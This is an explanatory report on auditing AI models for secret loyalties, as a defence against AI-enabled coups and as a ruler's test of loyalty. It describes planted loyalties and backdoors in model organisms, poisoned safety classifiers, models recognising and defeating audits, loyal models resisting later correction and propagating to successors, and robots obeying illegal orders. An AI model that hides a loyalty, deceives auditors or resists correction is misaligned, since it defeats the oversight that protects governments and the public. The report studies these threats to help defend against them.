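# Auditing AI for hidden loyalties as a defence against coups and as a ruler's test of loyalty

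## What it means for an AI to be loyal, and what an audit can examine

An AI model has a secret loyalty when somebody has deliberately trained it to advance one party's interests without telling the people who use, run or check it. Researchers want audits that can expose secret loyalties, largely because a model with one could help somebody seize power. A ruler might want the same audits to make sure that his AI systems are loyal only to him.

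Suppose a defence ministry buys a model to help its staff plan operations. The ministry tests it on past campaigns and invented ones, and each time the model recommends roughly what a good staff officer would. Then the government falls, two commanders issue conflicting orders, and the model's plans begin to favour one general. They send fuel to his brigades first, and the routes they give his rivals turn out to be slow. Each recommendation is plausible enough that a tired officer would sign it. The case is hypothetical, but ministries do buy such tools. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) list strategic planning among the uses covered by US Department of Defense contracts. They put the potential value of the department's AI contracts at $4.3 billion in August 2023, up from $269 million a year earlier.

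### Whose interests a model serves

A principal is the person, office or organisation whose interests an agent serves. A lawyer's principal, for example, is the client. The lawyer need not be fond of the client to be loyal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a lawyer's zealous service to a client as an example of unsentimental loyalty. A model can likewise be loyal without feeling anything, if its answers and actions tend to advance the principal's interests across many different situations.

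It is legitimate for a model to have principals, the parties it acts for. The constitution that Anthropic publishes for its model Claude, a long statement of how Claude should behave, names three kinds: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. *Loyal Agents* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to protect their principals, treats loyalty as a skill worth teaching. In that paper, a loyal agent finishes the job its principal gave it while guarding information an opponent could exploit, and an agent that refuses to talk does not count as loyal. The paper also points out that whether a disclosure harms the principal depends on who receives it and what they can do with it. If the planning model tells the general where the reserves are, that is ordinary staff work in peacetime but may be a betrayal during a mutiny. An auditor therefore often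 learns very little from one answer read without its context.

The ministry's model should be loyal to the ministry. The problem is loyalty to another principal whom nobody disclosed. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The actor might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. The definition also requires that someone caused the loyalty on purpose.

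Singular loyalty means the loyalty of AI systems to one leader or a small group, and unlike secret loyalty it can be open. The general's model has a loyalty that is both singular and secret. But if a president announced that every military model in the country takes its final orders from him personally, and wrote this into the procurement rules, the models' singular loyalty would be public. A model that secretly served a foreign intelligence agency would not have a singular loyalty, because its principal is a large organisation.

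Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny can perhaps deal with open loyalties, such as directives in a model's published specification, but that secret loyalties need technical work because they escape that attention. Their view of open loyalties is reasonable for a company that could lose customers, but less obviously right for a president who has announced his terms and whose public has no way to object.

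It also matters whether the principal is a person or an office. Suppose a general is chief of staff. A model loyal to the office will serve whoever holds it next, while a model loyal to the general will keep serving him after he retires or if he rebels. The two models may behave identically while he holds the post.

### Backdoors and accidents

Two other faults can look like a secret loyalty from outside. The first is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a planning model might omit a certain bridge from every map whenever the request contains a certain phrase. Joe Kwon explains in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026) that in the standard case the attacker chooses both the trigger and the response during training, and the model later responds almost by reflex. With a secret loyalty, the attacker supplies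 a goal and the model must work out how to pursue it. The model needs some representation of who the principal is and what he wants, and it must judge whether the situation offers an opening and whether acting would risk discovery, then choose a suitable action.

Banerjee and Aarne instead draw the line by how capable the model is. They argue that the method of attack may technically be the same in both cases, but that tampering which produces a crude bias in a weak model might produce a model that schemes patiently if the model is strong. They reserve the phrase "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme for the attacker without needing a trigger. Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* likewise excludes a model that merely drops its safeguards when it reads a password. This difference in usage explains an apparent contradiction in the literature. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in 2026 that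 models could not yet scheme on someone's behalf, while Kwon and colleagues wrote in the same year that people can already train secret loyalties into openly available models. This report follows the broader usage of Kwon and colleagues, so a loyalty that shows itself only in narrow circumstances still counts.

The model organisms in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) fall between the reflex and the schemer. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a known flaw so that they can test detection methods on it. These ones behaved as ordinary assistants until a user showed extreme views that, if acted on, would benefit a particular politician. They then encouraged the user to act. Lamerton and Roger call these circumstances the activation condition. A whole pattern of conversation can meet it, whereas a fixed string triggers a classic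 backdoor. They define the loyalty statistically: when the activation condition is present, outputs that favour the principal must be measurably more likely than before the tampering, and when it is absent, the model should behave as it did before.

By this definition, a loyal model need not act loyally every time. When Lamerton and Roger tested conversations that met the condition, the models showed the behaviour in about 70% of them, at all three model sizes they tried. A fixed-trigger backdoor that they trained for comparison almost always fired. When they substituted other politicians, the behaviour appeared in at most 1% of conversations. Without this kind of check, nobody could distinguish loyalty to one man from a general tendency towards extremism.

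A hidden loyalty can also be confused with a hidden objective that arose by accident. A hidden objective is any goal a model pursues without revealing it, whether or not someone planted it, and training can produce one that nobody intended. Perhaps our general wrote half the doctrine manuals in the training data, and the model learned from them to favour his plans. Or perhaps the model serves no principal and has learned to write plans that exercise umpires score highly. If the general's manuals are the cause, the ministry may see the same recommendations that a planted loyalty would produce, even though nobody planted one and no conspirator is waiting for the model to act.

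### How widely a loyalty activates, and how freely the model acts

Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth ranges from a narrow trigger chosen by the attacker to the model continuously assessing its situation. Action space breadth ranges from one act specified in advance to whatever the model judges most useful to its principal at the time. The planning model could be at either extreme on each dimension.

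| | The attacker fixed the action in advance | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | An order contains a code word, and the model sends fuel to the general's depot. | An order contains a code word, and the model works out what would help the general most. |
| **Wide activation** | Every plan that involves fuel gives the general's depot slightly too much. | In every task the model looks for a way to help the general, and usually finds it wiser to do nothing. |

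Most imaginable cases fall somewhere inside the square. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Dave Banerjee (2026) imagines a version of Claude that is helpful and harmless on 99% of queries but nudges conversations about the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions towards Pyongyang's framing. This loyalty has fairly narrow activation because it depends on the subject, but it needs no password, and the model has some freedom in what it writes. Banerjee worries most about loyalties with wide activation or a free choice of action. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes the extreme case, a model that pursues its hidden goal all the time, with its full strategic awareness.

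The two dimensions create different problems for an auditor. A model that acts on a code word shows no sign of its loyalty until somebody uses the word, but its behaviour is then crude and easy to recognise. A model that always looks for opportunities to act on its loyalty gives an auditor far more chances to catch it, but most of the time it will have done nothing wrong, and when it does act there is no fixed pattern to search for.

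### What a model is made of

Conventional software consists of instructions that a programmer wrote, and a suspicious reader can check them line by line. The AI models discussed here instead depend on weights, which the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes as the numerical parameters that define how a model behaves. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, and no single one represents an instruction such as "favour the general".

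Training sets the numerical values of the weights. The developer feeds the model a huge number of examples, the training data, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to bring the model's output closer to the examples. The first and longest stage, pre-training, uses trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), much of it text from the internet. Fine-tuning comes later and uses a much smaller, chosen set of examples to give the model a particular manner or skill. For instance, the ministry's supplier might fine-tune a general-purpose model on staff-college exercises. A loyalty can enter at either stage. Banerjee and Aarne point out that outsiders can contaminate public text but have little control over whether it survives filtering, while interfering with fine-tuning usually requires an insider.

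The weights don't change while the finished model is in use. The computer turns each request into long lists of numbers, and the model's layers transform those lists one after another until they yield a probability for each possible next token. The intermediate numbers are called internal activations, a term unrelated to the "activation" of a loyalty. They are new for every request, and they are the closest thing to a record of what the model was computing when it recommended the slow road.

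### Behaviour, internals and training records

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether a model has undesired or undisclosed goals. What it can find depends heavily on what the auditor is allowed to access, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) categorises access on that basis.

With black-box access, an auditor can put requests to the model and study the answers. A black-box audit of the planning model would consist largely of invented crises. The auditors might run each crisis twice, swapping only the names of the general and his rival. If the general gets more fuel both times, that is evidence of favouritism, but if his rival gets more after the swap, the general may just have had the better ground. Auditors need not write every test by hand. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for auditing methods, uses an AI agent that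 questions the suspect model over many turns and then guesses what behaviour someone planted in it.

It is hard to find a crisis that would reveal a hidden loyalty. Casper and colleagues compare black-box auditing to judging a program without reading its source code. They note that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors rely on hunches about which ones matter. A thousand logistics exercises will not reveal a loyalty that affects the model's behaviour only during a mutiny. Worse, a developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust the model's answers on those cases without fixing the flaw.

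White-box access adds the weights, the internal activations and the freedom to fine-tune the model. A white-box audit could therefore look for a loyalty even during tasks in which the model does nothing disloyal. Kwon suggests checking whether a model treats one actor's interests as having special status, and whether it assigns non-negligible probability to actions that would help that actor even when it selects something else. In the ministry's case, the auditors would expect to find plenty of information about the general, since a planning model without information about its own commanders would be useless. They would have to show that the general's advantage affects the model's choices in a way that his rival's does not. Military secrecy does not necessarily rule out such an audit, because auditors could be given what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, which lets them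 run any analysis they like on a model but not copy its weights.

The remaining material lies outside the model and includes the training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Casper and colleagues call access to it outside-the-box access. An auditor might find a batch of fine-tuning exercises in which the general's plan always wins, with a log entry showing who added it and when. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep such logs, along with signed records of the model at each stage of training. The ministry could use these to check that the model now running is the one it approved. Training records are also the best evidence on whether a loyalty was an accident. Tests and internal measurements may establish that the model favours the general, but an auditor would need something like the log entry to tell whether a colonel planted that loyalty or the training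 data happened to include too many of the general's manuals.

An auditor with any of this material may try to expose a loyalty or to certify one. Exposing a loyalty means showing that the model serves an undisclosed principal, such as the general. Certifying one means showing that the model serves a named principal, such as the ministry or a ruler, and has no competing loyalty or goal.

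## The case that audits protect against coups

People who want auditors to expose AI's hidden loyalties as a defence against coups start from the fact that coups have until now depended on many people. A general planning to topple a government needs officers who will carry out his orders and many more who will stand aside. A president planning to escape the courts and parliament needs judges, officials and police to go along with it. Any of these people may refuse, or talk to a journalist. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

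Davidson explained the reasoning in a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan on episode 46 of Filan's podcast, AXRP. He relies partly on Naunihal Singh's book about military coups, *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so plotters try to make the result look settled, for instance by capturing a radio station and announcing that the senior generals support them. A minority can win this way if nobody contradicts it. Davidson applies the idea to an army that relies on AI. He thinks a coup could succeed if 10% of the army's AI systems secretly served the plotter and the other 90% defaulted to inaction during a constitutional crisis. An auditor who has cleared 90% of the systems may therefore have done very little to prevent a coup.

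### From one model to an army

The secret-loyalty path starts inside an AI company, when the chief executive or somebody else with enough access plants a loyalty in a model that the company uses for its own research. At first the model controls nothing important outside the company. But as it takes over more of the research, it writes code, prepares training data and helps to test new models, so it can give its successor the same loyalty. That successor can do the same for the next model, without further human tampering. The company then sells its models to ministries and armed forces, which use them to draft plans, write software and eventually run equipment. By the time a crisis comes, models throughout the state are secretly loyal to the chief executive.

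In a research note for Forethought, Davidson argues that the danger becomes serious once AI matches human experts at AI research. Companies have already handed a lot of that research to their models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase. The share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of the agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of those, or roughly one in a million of all transcripts. People still set the broad direction of research and decide which models to release. Pistillo and colleagues worry about models that acquire bad goals by accident, but the same lack of supervision would also make a planted loyalty harder to detect.

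The later steps are less certain. Davidson expects militaries to use hundreds of specialised systems that interact in complicated ways, rather than one general-purpose model that controls every drone directly. The loyal model would have to help design these systems so that they all ultimately answered to the plotter. Military contractors would review the designs, and armed forces already look for foreign tampering. Davidson thinks this step might be impossible. When asked, he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States by any route at 10%, but called the number "very made up".

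### Where an audit could break the chain

The best time for an audit is before the first model starts doing research, because the auditors then have only one model to check. Later they would have to check every successor and everything the successors had built. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate the harm of delay with an imagined case set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence compromises a popular coding model and the developer finds out nine months later. By then the model has written so much software that governments and companies have to rebuild years of it, because they cannot tell which code is safe.

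Each successor needs an audit too, and its predecessor should not run it. That is hard to arrange because, as Pistillo and colleagues note, AI agents already create much of the material that developers use to test new models, and then summarise the results. Monitors can also be corrupted. In a summary of their research agenda, Kwon and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 32 poisoned examples were needed to put a backdoor into a classifier, a model that screens another model's conversations for danger. The damage to the classifier's other defences was small enough for testers to miss. Kwon and colleagues therefore want governments to get their evaluation tools from someone other than the model's supplier.

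The last opportunity comes when a ministry buys the model. An audit at this stage could still keep the model out of the army, but it would not help if the company later delivered a different one. In his research note, Davidson says companies should do three things together: make it impossible for anyone to swap a widely used model or change its standing instructions, audit the trained model, and keep a tamper-proof record of all its training data. In January 2026 he suspected that the leading companies did only the audits. If so, a plotter's easiest route is to let the auditors approve one model and then run another.

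Better auditing methods cannot fix that problem, and Davidson would devote only about 5% of additional research effort to it, mostly to demonstrate the danger. He would devote about 55% to cases where companies prevent swaps but lack full training records, and 40% to cases where they do all three. He thinks companies will more likely than not keep full records by the time a planted loyalty could be catastrophic, because AI will be able to do much of the engineering by then.

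Kwon and colleagues find gaps in every existing layer of defence. Inspecting training data is not enough, because data that looks innocent can still pass on a trait. Tests of behaviour may fail if the model recognises that somebody is testing it. Researchers who examine a model's internals have to separate loyalty to a person from ordinary knowledge about him, and live monitoring depends on the monitor being sound. Their agenda proposes work in five directions:

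- building model organisms whose loyalties vary in how widely they activate and how freely the model acts
- trying existing detection methods on those models
- finding out which ways of planting a loyalty are practical
- protecting the monitors and other safety infrastructure
- learning to detect and remove a loyalty after training, without knowing what triggers it

The first and third items could also help an attacker. When a reader raised this, one of the researchers agreed that the work was dual-use, but suggested that a team could publish its study of a loyal model without describing how it made the model. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that the market alone will pay for enough defensive work, so they recommend exercises in which intelligence agencies attack AI companies' infrastructure and private security firms try to poison leading models.

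### Five reasons for optimism

Dave Banerjee argued in May 2026 that planted loyalties are strictly easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, in which a model picks up harmful goals that nobody gave it. His five reasons vary considerably in strength.

Defenders who know how an attacker might plant a loyalty can plant one in their own model, study the traces it leaves and look for the same traces in other models. They can't do this for a goal that arises by accident in some unknown way. The attacker also needs a way to check that the loyalty took hold, and defenders might discover and use the same check. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, meaning that such a detection method is possible but not necessarily likely.

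But an attacker who knows which audits the company runs can also rehearse, revising his model until it passes them. Davidson thinks this makes planted loyalties a harder problem than accidental goals in one respect. A model with accidental goals would have to work out alone, on its first attempt, how to pass tests it had never seen, while a planted loyalty might have a large research effort behind it. For this reason, he expects secret loyalties to become feasible sooner than accidental scheming. Banerjee and Davidson can both be right, because the advantage goes to whichever side knows more about the other's methods. Davidson suggests that the company keep some details of its audits secret and let the auditors test the model with plenty of computing power after the attacker has committed to his approach. He has also proposed an experiment in which one team gets the code for the best automated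 audits and tries to produce a secretly loyal model that reliably passes them.

Banerjee's second reason is that a human has to give the order. He expects attackers to wait until automated AI researchers can do the difficult technical work, and then to instruct them in something close to ordinary language. Defenders could watch for such instructions without understanding everything the AI does. This would be a real advantage in a company that logged every conversation, but Banerjee worries most about senior executives, partly because they can bypass monitoring. Some loyalties may not even require an automated researcher, since ordinary fine-tuning was enough for the narrow ones that Lamerton and Roger studied.

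His third reason is that if Anthropic's model secretly serves someone, OpenAI's probably doesn't, because that person would have had to get inside both companies. Accidental misalignment, by contrast, may well affect all the leading models at once if alignment turns out to be hard for everyone. A government that suspected one model of a secret loyalty could therefore give the same task to three models from separate companies and have them check one another's work. Davidson also suggests building this check into weapons, so that one company's model controls a robot and another company's can shut it down.

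Cross-checking is probably the most practical of the five ideas while several companies are roughly level. It becomes much weaker if one of them pulls far ahead, since a model cannot find treachery in a stronger model's plan if it cannot follow the plan. Banerjee concedes that cross-checking is not a complete answer. He thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead as AI speeds up AI research, and he sees no easy way to prevent this, because antitrust law is a poor fit for a company that wins on merit. Even among equals, a disagreement between models would only be a reason to investigate, since honest models can disagree too.

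Fourth, catching a planted loyalty can let a company remove its cause. Once the company identifies the researcher responsible, it can fire him, lock him out and support his prosecution, then train the model again with more confidence. A bad goal that arose by accident, by contrast, may reappear in a second training run. Banerjee admits that the argument is weaker against foreign states, which are hard to expel from a computer network and harder to prosecute. The argument also depends on investigators identifying the culprit correctly. If a model favours a general, one of his enemies might have planted the loyalty to ruin him.

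The fifth reason, and the one most directly useful to an auditor, is that a planted loyalty serves somebody, whereas an accidental goal could be almost anything. Relatively few people have both the motive and the means to plant a loyalty. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals: senior officials of hostile states, senior officials of the United States and its allies, and the heads of AI companies. Including all the technical insiders with access to training adds another 500 to 2,000 of lower priority. An auditor could check the names one at a time. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues likewise think that a loyalty to a specific principal gives defenders something to look for. They want auditors to compare each candidate with matched controls, meaning similar people whom nobody suspects.

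Testing 2,000 names is feasible, but false alarms would be a problem. If a test wrongly flags one innocent name in a hundred, testing 25 names carries roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one false alarm. With 2,000 names, the auditors should expect about 20, each implicating a real person in something close to treason. A short list of principals narrows the search, but for each name the auditors still have to find the circumstances in which the model would reveal its loyalty. Kwon and colleagues note that asking Lamerton and Roger's models directly never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its broad structure.

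### Impersonating the principal

A model with a hidden loyalty may need to identify its principal, a weakness that a model with accidental goals lacks. A model meant to take his orders must recognise him, and one meant to serve his interests as they change needs a way to learn what they are. An auditor can exploit this by impersonating him.

Auditors of the ministry's planning model might send it a request it ought to refuse, such as concealing a fuel shipment from the minister, once in the general's name and again in the names of other officers of the same rank. If the model obeys only the general, that is evidence of a hidden loyalty to him. The auditors would have to choose a request that the model should refuse from anyone in the general's post, because the post carries some legitimate privileges that the model should respect.

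Crude impersonation would probably fail. An attacker can foresee that somebody will type "I am the general", and may have prepared the model to expect a password or private knowledge instead. The auditors would need a convincing imitation, perhaps with realistic correspondence and a plausible crisis. Impersonation is also useless if the model never needs to hear from its principal because the attacker fixed the action in advance, for instance by making every plan send slightly too much fuel to one depot.

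### Deterrence

Audits that often miss planted loyalties could still prevent a coup if the risk of getting caught discouraged people from planting them. Banerjee regards deterrence as the realistic goal. For it to work, people must believe they could be caught and punished, so he wants investigators and legal procedures ready as well as technical tools.

Suppose a plotter values success at *G* and the loss from being caught at *L*, and estimates his chance of being caught at *p*. If those are the only two outcomes, the attempt is worth making when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*. When *G* and *L* are equal, a detection rate just above 50% deters him. But if he values ruling a country at nine times what he stands to lose, audits must catch him more than 90% of the time. Deterrence will therefore work better on a comfortable engineer than on somebody who already faces prison if he leaves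 office.

Davidson points out that a loyalty a company plants today might pass every available test but be caught five years later by a better test run on a stored copy of the weights. He suggests that each company deposit a copy with a trusted third party, so that a guilty executive could not delete the evidence. The third party could compare cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the weights, to check that the deposited copy matched the model in use. If new methods gave a 10% chance of detection each year, independently of earlier failures, the total chance over five years would be about 41%. The deposit deters a plotter only if the loyalty has to stay hidden for a long time before he can use it. A plotter who expects to control the courts within two years has little reason to fear a test in the fifth.

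Filan suggested another reason for a plotter to hesitate. A plotter who builds a model that hides its loyalty from everyone else has shown that such deception is possible, so he should ask whether the model is also hiding something from him. Even if he is 95% sure that it is loyal to him, he runs a 5% risk of handing the country to a model with goals of its own. Davidson was not convinced, because the company might have private tests that the model had never practised against, and its leaders might be willing to release a model at that level of risk anyway. But he accepted that a plotter would want to spread his models through the army faster than a cautious company would, so a real fear of misalignment might hold him back.

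### If the plotter controls the audits

One objection is that the person seizing power may be the auditors' employer. A chief executive who wants a secretly loyal model can cancel the audit, choose friendly auditors or order them to stop. Davidson grants much of this. He says the ideal conspiracy would include both the team that shapes the model's character and the team that tests it, but the first team could carry out the plot alone if it could read the second team's code.

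Davidson proposes dividing control so that no single person can switch off every check. Inside the company, the people who train the model should have no access to the audit code. Kwon and colleagues would also bar executives from altering the training process on their own authority. Outside the company, rivals could audit each other's models, and a third party holding the weights could run tests that the chief executive had no power to stop. Davidson also expects governments to demand strong assurances before they put a model into military use, which would give companies a commercial reason to make their models trustworthy even to people who distrust their staff.

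Davidson also asks employees to decide in advance what would make them report their employer and to insist on positive evidence that nobody has planted a loyalty. He is much less comfortable with an employee secretly training a model to resist coups, because that is so similar to the act it is supposed to prevent.

These replies are fairly persuasive if the safeguards exist before anyone begins to plot. A chief executive would then have to dismantle them one by one, and colleagues or customers might ask why. The replies are much weaker for a company that has only an internal audit team, because its chief executive can dissolve that team quickly.

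Besides audits, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules that stop AI systems from assisting a coup, more openness about what AI companies are doing, and wider sharing of advanced capabilities so that no small group has the best AI to itself. Davidson calls these recommendations very high-level and would like somebody to turn them into contracts between governments and AI companies. He also wants military AI systems to report to many different people, which matters most when the plotter is a head of state. Davidson thinks current US law might allow a president to have military robots programmed to obey him. Auditors could not expose that loyalty because it would already be public.

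## The case that audits give a ruler agents he can trust

If a robot openly obeys the president, an audit will not find a hidden loyalty to him. The president might still want the audit, because he needs to know that the robot will obey him in a crisis and is not more loyal to someone else. Rulers have long had this worry about human subordinates, and political economists have a simple model of how they respond.

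### Loyal mediocrities

Konstantin Sonin argued in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013) that dictators generally prefer less competent subordinates, because competent ones recognise the leader's weaknesses and change sides sooner. He was explaining a model that he and Georgy Egorov built in *Dictators and Their Viziers*. A dictator accepts even less competence when his hold on power is weak, or when he fears what will happen to him after he loses it.

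An example with invented numbers shows the logic. A plotter asks the ruler's chief minister to join him. One plotter in four is strong enough to win with the minister's help, and the others will fail even with it. The minister values his present post at 1, a place in the plotter's government at 2, and the punishment for joining a failed plot at −3. If he can't tell strong plotters from weak ones, he expects ¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−3) = −1.75 from joining. This is worse than the 1 he gets from keeping his post, so he always stays loyal. A minister with perfect judgement joins every strong plotter and refuses the rest.

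Most ministers fall somewhere between the two. For them, joining a plot is worthwhile only if they are more than 80% sure that the plotter is strong. Since most plotters are weak, a minister can be that sure only if he judges plotters correctly more than about 92% of the time. A less accurate minister may like the ruler no better than a more accurate one does, but he is no danger to the ruler because he can never be sure enough to join.

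Suppose a year in power is worth 1 to a ruler with a mediocre minister and 1.1 with a competent one, but the competent minister brings him down whenever a strong plotter appears.

| The ruler's situation | Value of a year with a mediocre minister | Value of a year with a competent minister |
|---|---|---|
| A plot in 10% of years | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| A plot in 60% of years | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| A plot in 10% of years, and losing power costs him a further 4 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

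Only a ruler who faces few plots and could retire safely hires a competent minister. Either frequent plots or the prospect of execution after losing power is enough to deter him.

Sonin's own example of a frightened ruler is Hitler, who in the last months of the war replaced professional commanders with men who had helped him found the Nazi Party. Sonin thought the same preference for loyalty over competence explained why Russia had election officials who lacked basic mathematics, and why Vladimir Putin kept a press secretary who often failed to brief him properly. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin add repression, which makes a ruler less likely to fall but gives him more to lose if he does. The ruler then puts still more weight on loyalty, and nobody well informed is in a position to stop his worst decisions.

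The plotter in these examples is an outsider, but the minister may want the throne for himself. In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach previews a model of that case, which he is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja. In their model, some rulers are so bad at winning a contest for power that they do best with no right-hand man. Idi Amin ruled for eight years without a regular one and often served as his own defence minister. A very able ruler can risk having an able deputy, as Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü, but Gehlbach calls such partnerships exceptional.

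### Agents without interests of their own

AI agents might free a ruler from this trade-off because a developer has some control over their goals. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), a paper on whose goals AI systems should serve, notes that economists have mostly studied how to bring an agent's actions into line with the principal's wishes, while AI alignment researchers try to give the agent goals that lead to the outcomes the principal wants. In the example above, the ruler can pay the minister more or punish traitors more harshly, but he can't remove the minister's interest in joining the winning side. A developer might be able to build a model that has no such interest.

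Egorov and Sonin wrote about people, so applying their model to AI is an inference, but the result is fairly clear. In their model, a minister's competence endangers the ruler only because the minister uses it for himself. A loyal AI that could recognise a strong plotter would report him. The ruler could then choose the most capable AI available and give it wide discretion. *Aligned with Whom?* notes that successful delegation requires such discretion.

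Insecure rulers have the most to gain. With a competent agent who never betrays him, every ruler in the table gets 1.10. The secure ruler was already getting 1.07 from his human minister, while the other two had settled for 1.00. Amin would have gained even more, because he could have had a defence minister without fearing that the minister would stage a coup.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and colleagues describe how leaders might get such agents. In their military scenario, a country facing a dangerous rival buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody settles which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out illegal orders. In a second scenario, a popular president announces that AI systems across the executive branch will put his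 directives first, with minimal legal checks. Officials resign and newspapers protest, but the courts let him go ahead. In a third, managers at an AI company replace senior engineers with a system that will follow any legal instruction, after arguing that ethical limits would slow it down.

These scenarios don't require anyone to be planning a coup. Davidson and colleagues point out that an obedient AI system serves a leader's everyday goals, and that institutional leaders have legitimate authority, which makes it hard to specify exactly when the system should refuse them. They also expect considerable pressure against such obedience, especially in armed forces, where many people will want AI to follow the law. A president who expects to leave office also has a reason to avoid demanding it, because his successor would inherit the precedent.

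In the military scenario, the president doesn't know what his robots would do. Davidson and colleagues think armies are more likely to deploy AI whose training never covered coups than AI trained specifically for them, so its behaviour in a coup might be unclear to everyone beforehand. They note that much of the work of staging a coup today lies in finding out who would support it, and that a plotter who could reliably assess which AI systems would do so would run much less risk. They also imagine a head of state asking advanced AI advisers whether his military systems are loyal enough. So their work already contains the basic claim that a ruler gains from knowing which machines will follow him. It is a small inference that he could use an alignment audit to find out.

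### Why obedience in peacetime is not enough

The ruler also has to worry about everyone who handled the model before he got it. Davidson and colleagues think a model is most likely to be made secretly loyal to an executive at a leading AI company, but they also mention government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries. They expect major powers to have some insiders in one another's top AI projects. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists several partnerships between defence contractors and AI developers, including Anduril with OpenAI and Lockheed Martin with Meta, and a ruler who buys from such a partnership has to worry about the staff of both companies.

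He could build the model at home instead, but then he has to trust whoever runs the project. Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with an invented official, Nathan Reeves, whom the US government puts in charge of a national AI project in 2030. Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them make all later systems secretly loyal to him. The armed forces test the resulting drones and tanks and find nothing wrong. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. The danger of giving an able minister too much power is very old, but Reeves, unlike earlier ministers, needs no human supporters.

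In AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a chief executive makes his company's models secretly loyal to him just before the president creates a committee to oversee them. The committee believes it shares control. The models go on to advise the government and help design the army's weapons, and the president ends up as a figurehead. At one stage, rival companies get permission to audit the leading model with their own AI. The model detects the tests and defeats them, and the clean result helps persuade the government that the rivals are merely jealous. The scenario shows how a bad audit could leave a ruler worse off than no audit, because he acts on the result.

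How sure the ruler must be of the AI's loyalty depends on how much it helps him and how much he would suffer if he lost power. Let *g* be the extra value the AI gives him compared with a mediocre minister, *L* the further harm he suffers if he loses power, and *h* the chance that, in a given year, the AI removes him from power on somebody else's behalf. He gains from using it if (1 + *g*)(1 − *h*) − *hL* is greater than 1, so *h* must be below *g*/(1 + *g* + *L*). For the frightened ruler in the table, with *g* at 0.1 and *L* at 4, the limit is about 2%. If he did not face a firing squad on losing power, and *L* were therefore 0, the limit would be about 9%.

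Suppose the frightened ruler thinks there is a 10% chance that the model secretly serves a rival who would use it against him this year. If an audit catches eight in ten planted loyalties and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2.2%, slightly more than he will accept. If the audit catches nine in ten, the chance falls to about 1.1%, and he can use the model. These figures are invented, but they show how a modest improvement in auditing could change a ruler's mind. If AI doubled the value of his year in power, he would accept a risk of nearly 17%, so he might skip the audit. A ruler under military pressure might therefore take a model that he had hardly checked.

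Audits have a large advantage over older ways of testing loyalty. A ruler can't inspect the minds of ten thousand officers, and those who pass an interrogation may turn against him later. But he may be able to run ten thousand robots on copies of one model, so a single thorough audit covers them all until somebody changes the model. Relying on one model also makes a mistake much more damaging. Davidson and colleagues note that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. A ruler who misjudged the model would lose every robot at once.

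### The planter has to check too

Banerjee points out that an attacker who plants a loyalty in a model needs to check whether it took hold. A ruler who orders a model that serves him personally has the same need, but he may be able to plant and check the loyalty openly and with the state's money.

The model might learn a different loyalty from the one the ruler intended. Banerjee imagines someone trying to train a model to serve Kim Jong Un and getting one that supports any authoritarian government. Such a model might pass every test in peacetime and then support a general who seized the capital. So the ruler would want to repeat each test with other names, as Lamerton and Roger did with other politicians. Banerjee doubts that this training problem will stop many attackers, because the loyalties Lamerton and Roger planted, and those in another experiment, stayed as narrow as the researchers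 intended.

Later training might also remove the loyalty. If an attacker plants one in the ninth month of a year-long training run, it has to survive three more months of training by people who don't know it is there, and developers keep training their models after release. Banerjee thinks the attacker would have to make the model resist correction. A ruler who controls all later training has an easier task, because he can check the model again after each update. If a foreign company supplies the updates, though, each one gives somebody a new chance to change the model's loyalty, and the ruler may learn little from an earlier audit.

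A ruler can use the planter's check to show that the model serves him, because he knows what loyalty he asked for. But to find a loyalty that a foreign service planted, he would want that service's check, which the service has good reason to keep secret. His spies might steal it, or his researchers might recreate it by planting loyalties in their own models, a method Banerjee suggests for defenders. He could also use whatever those defenders publish.

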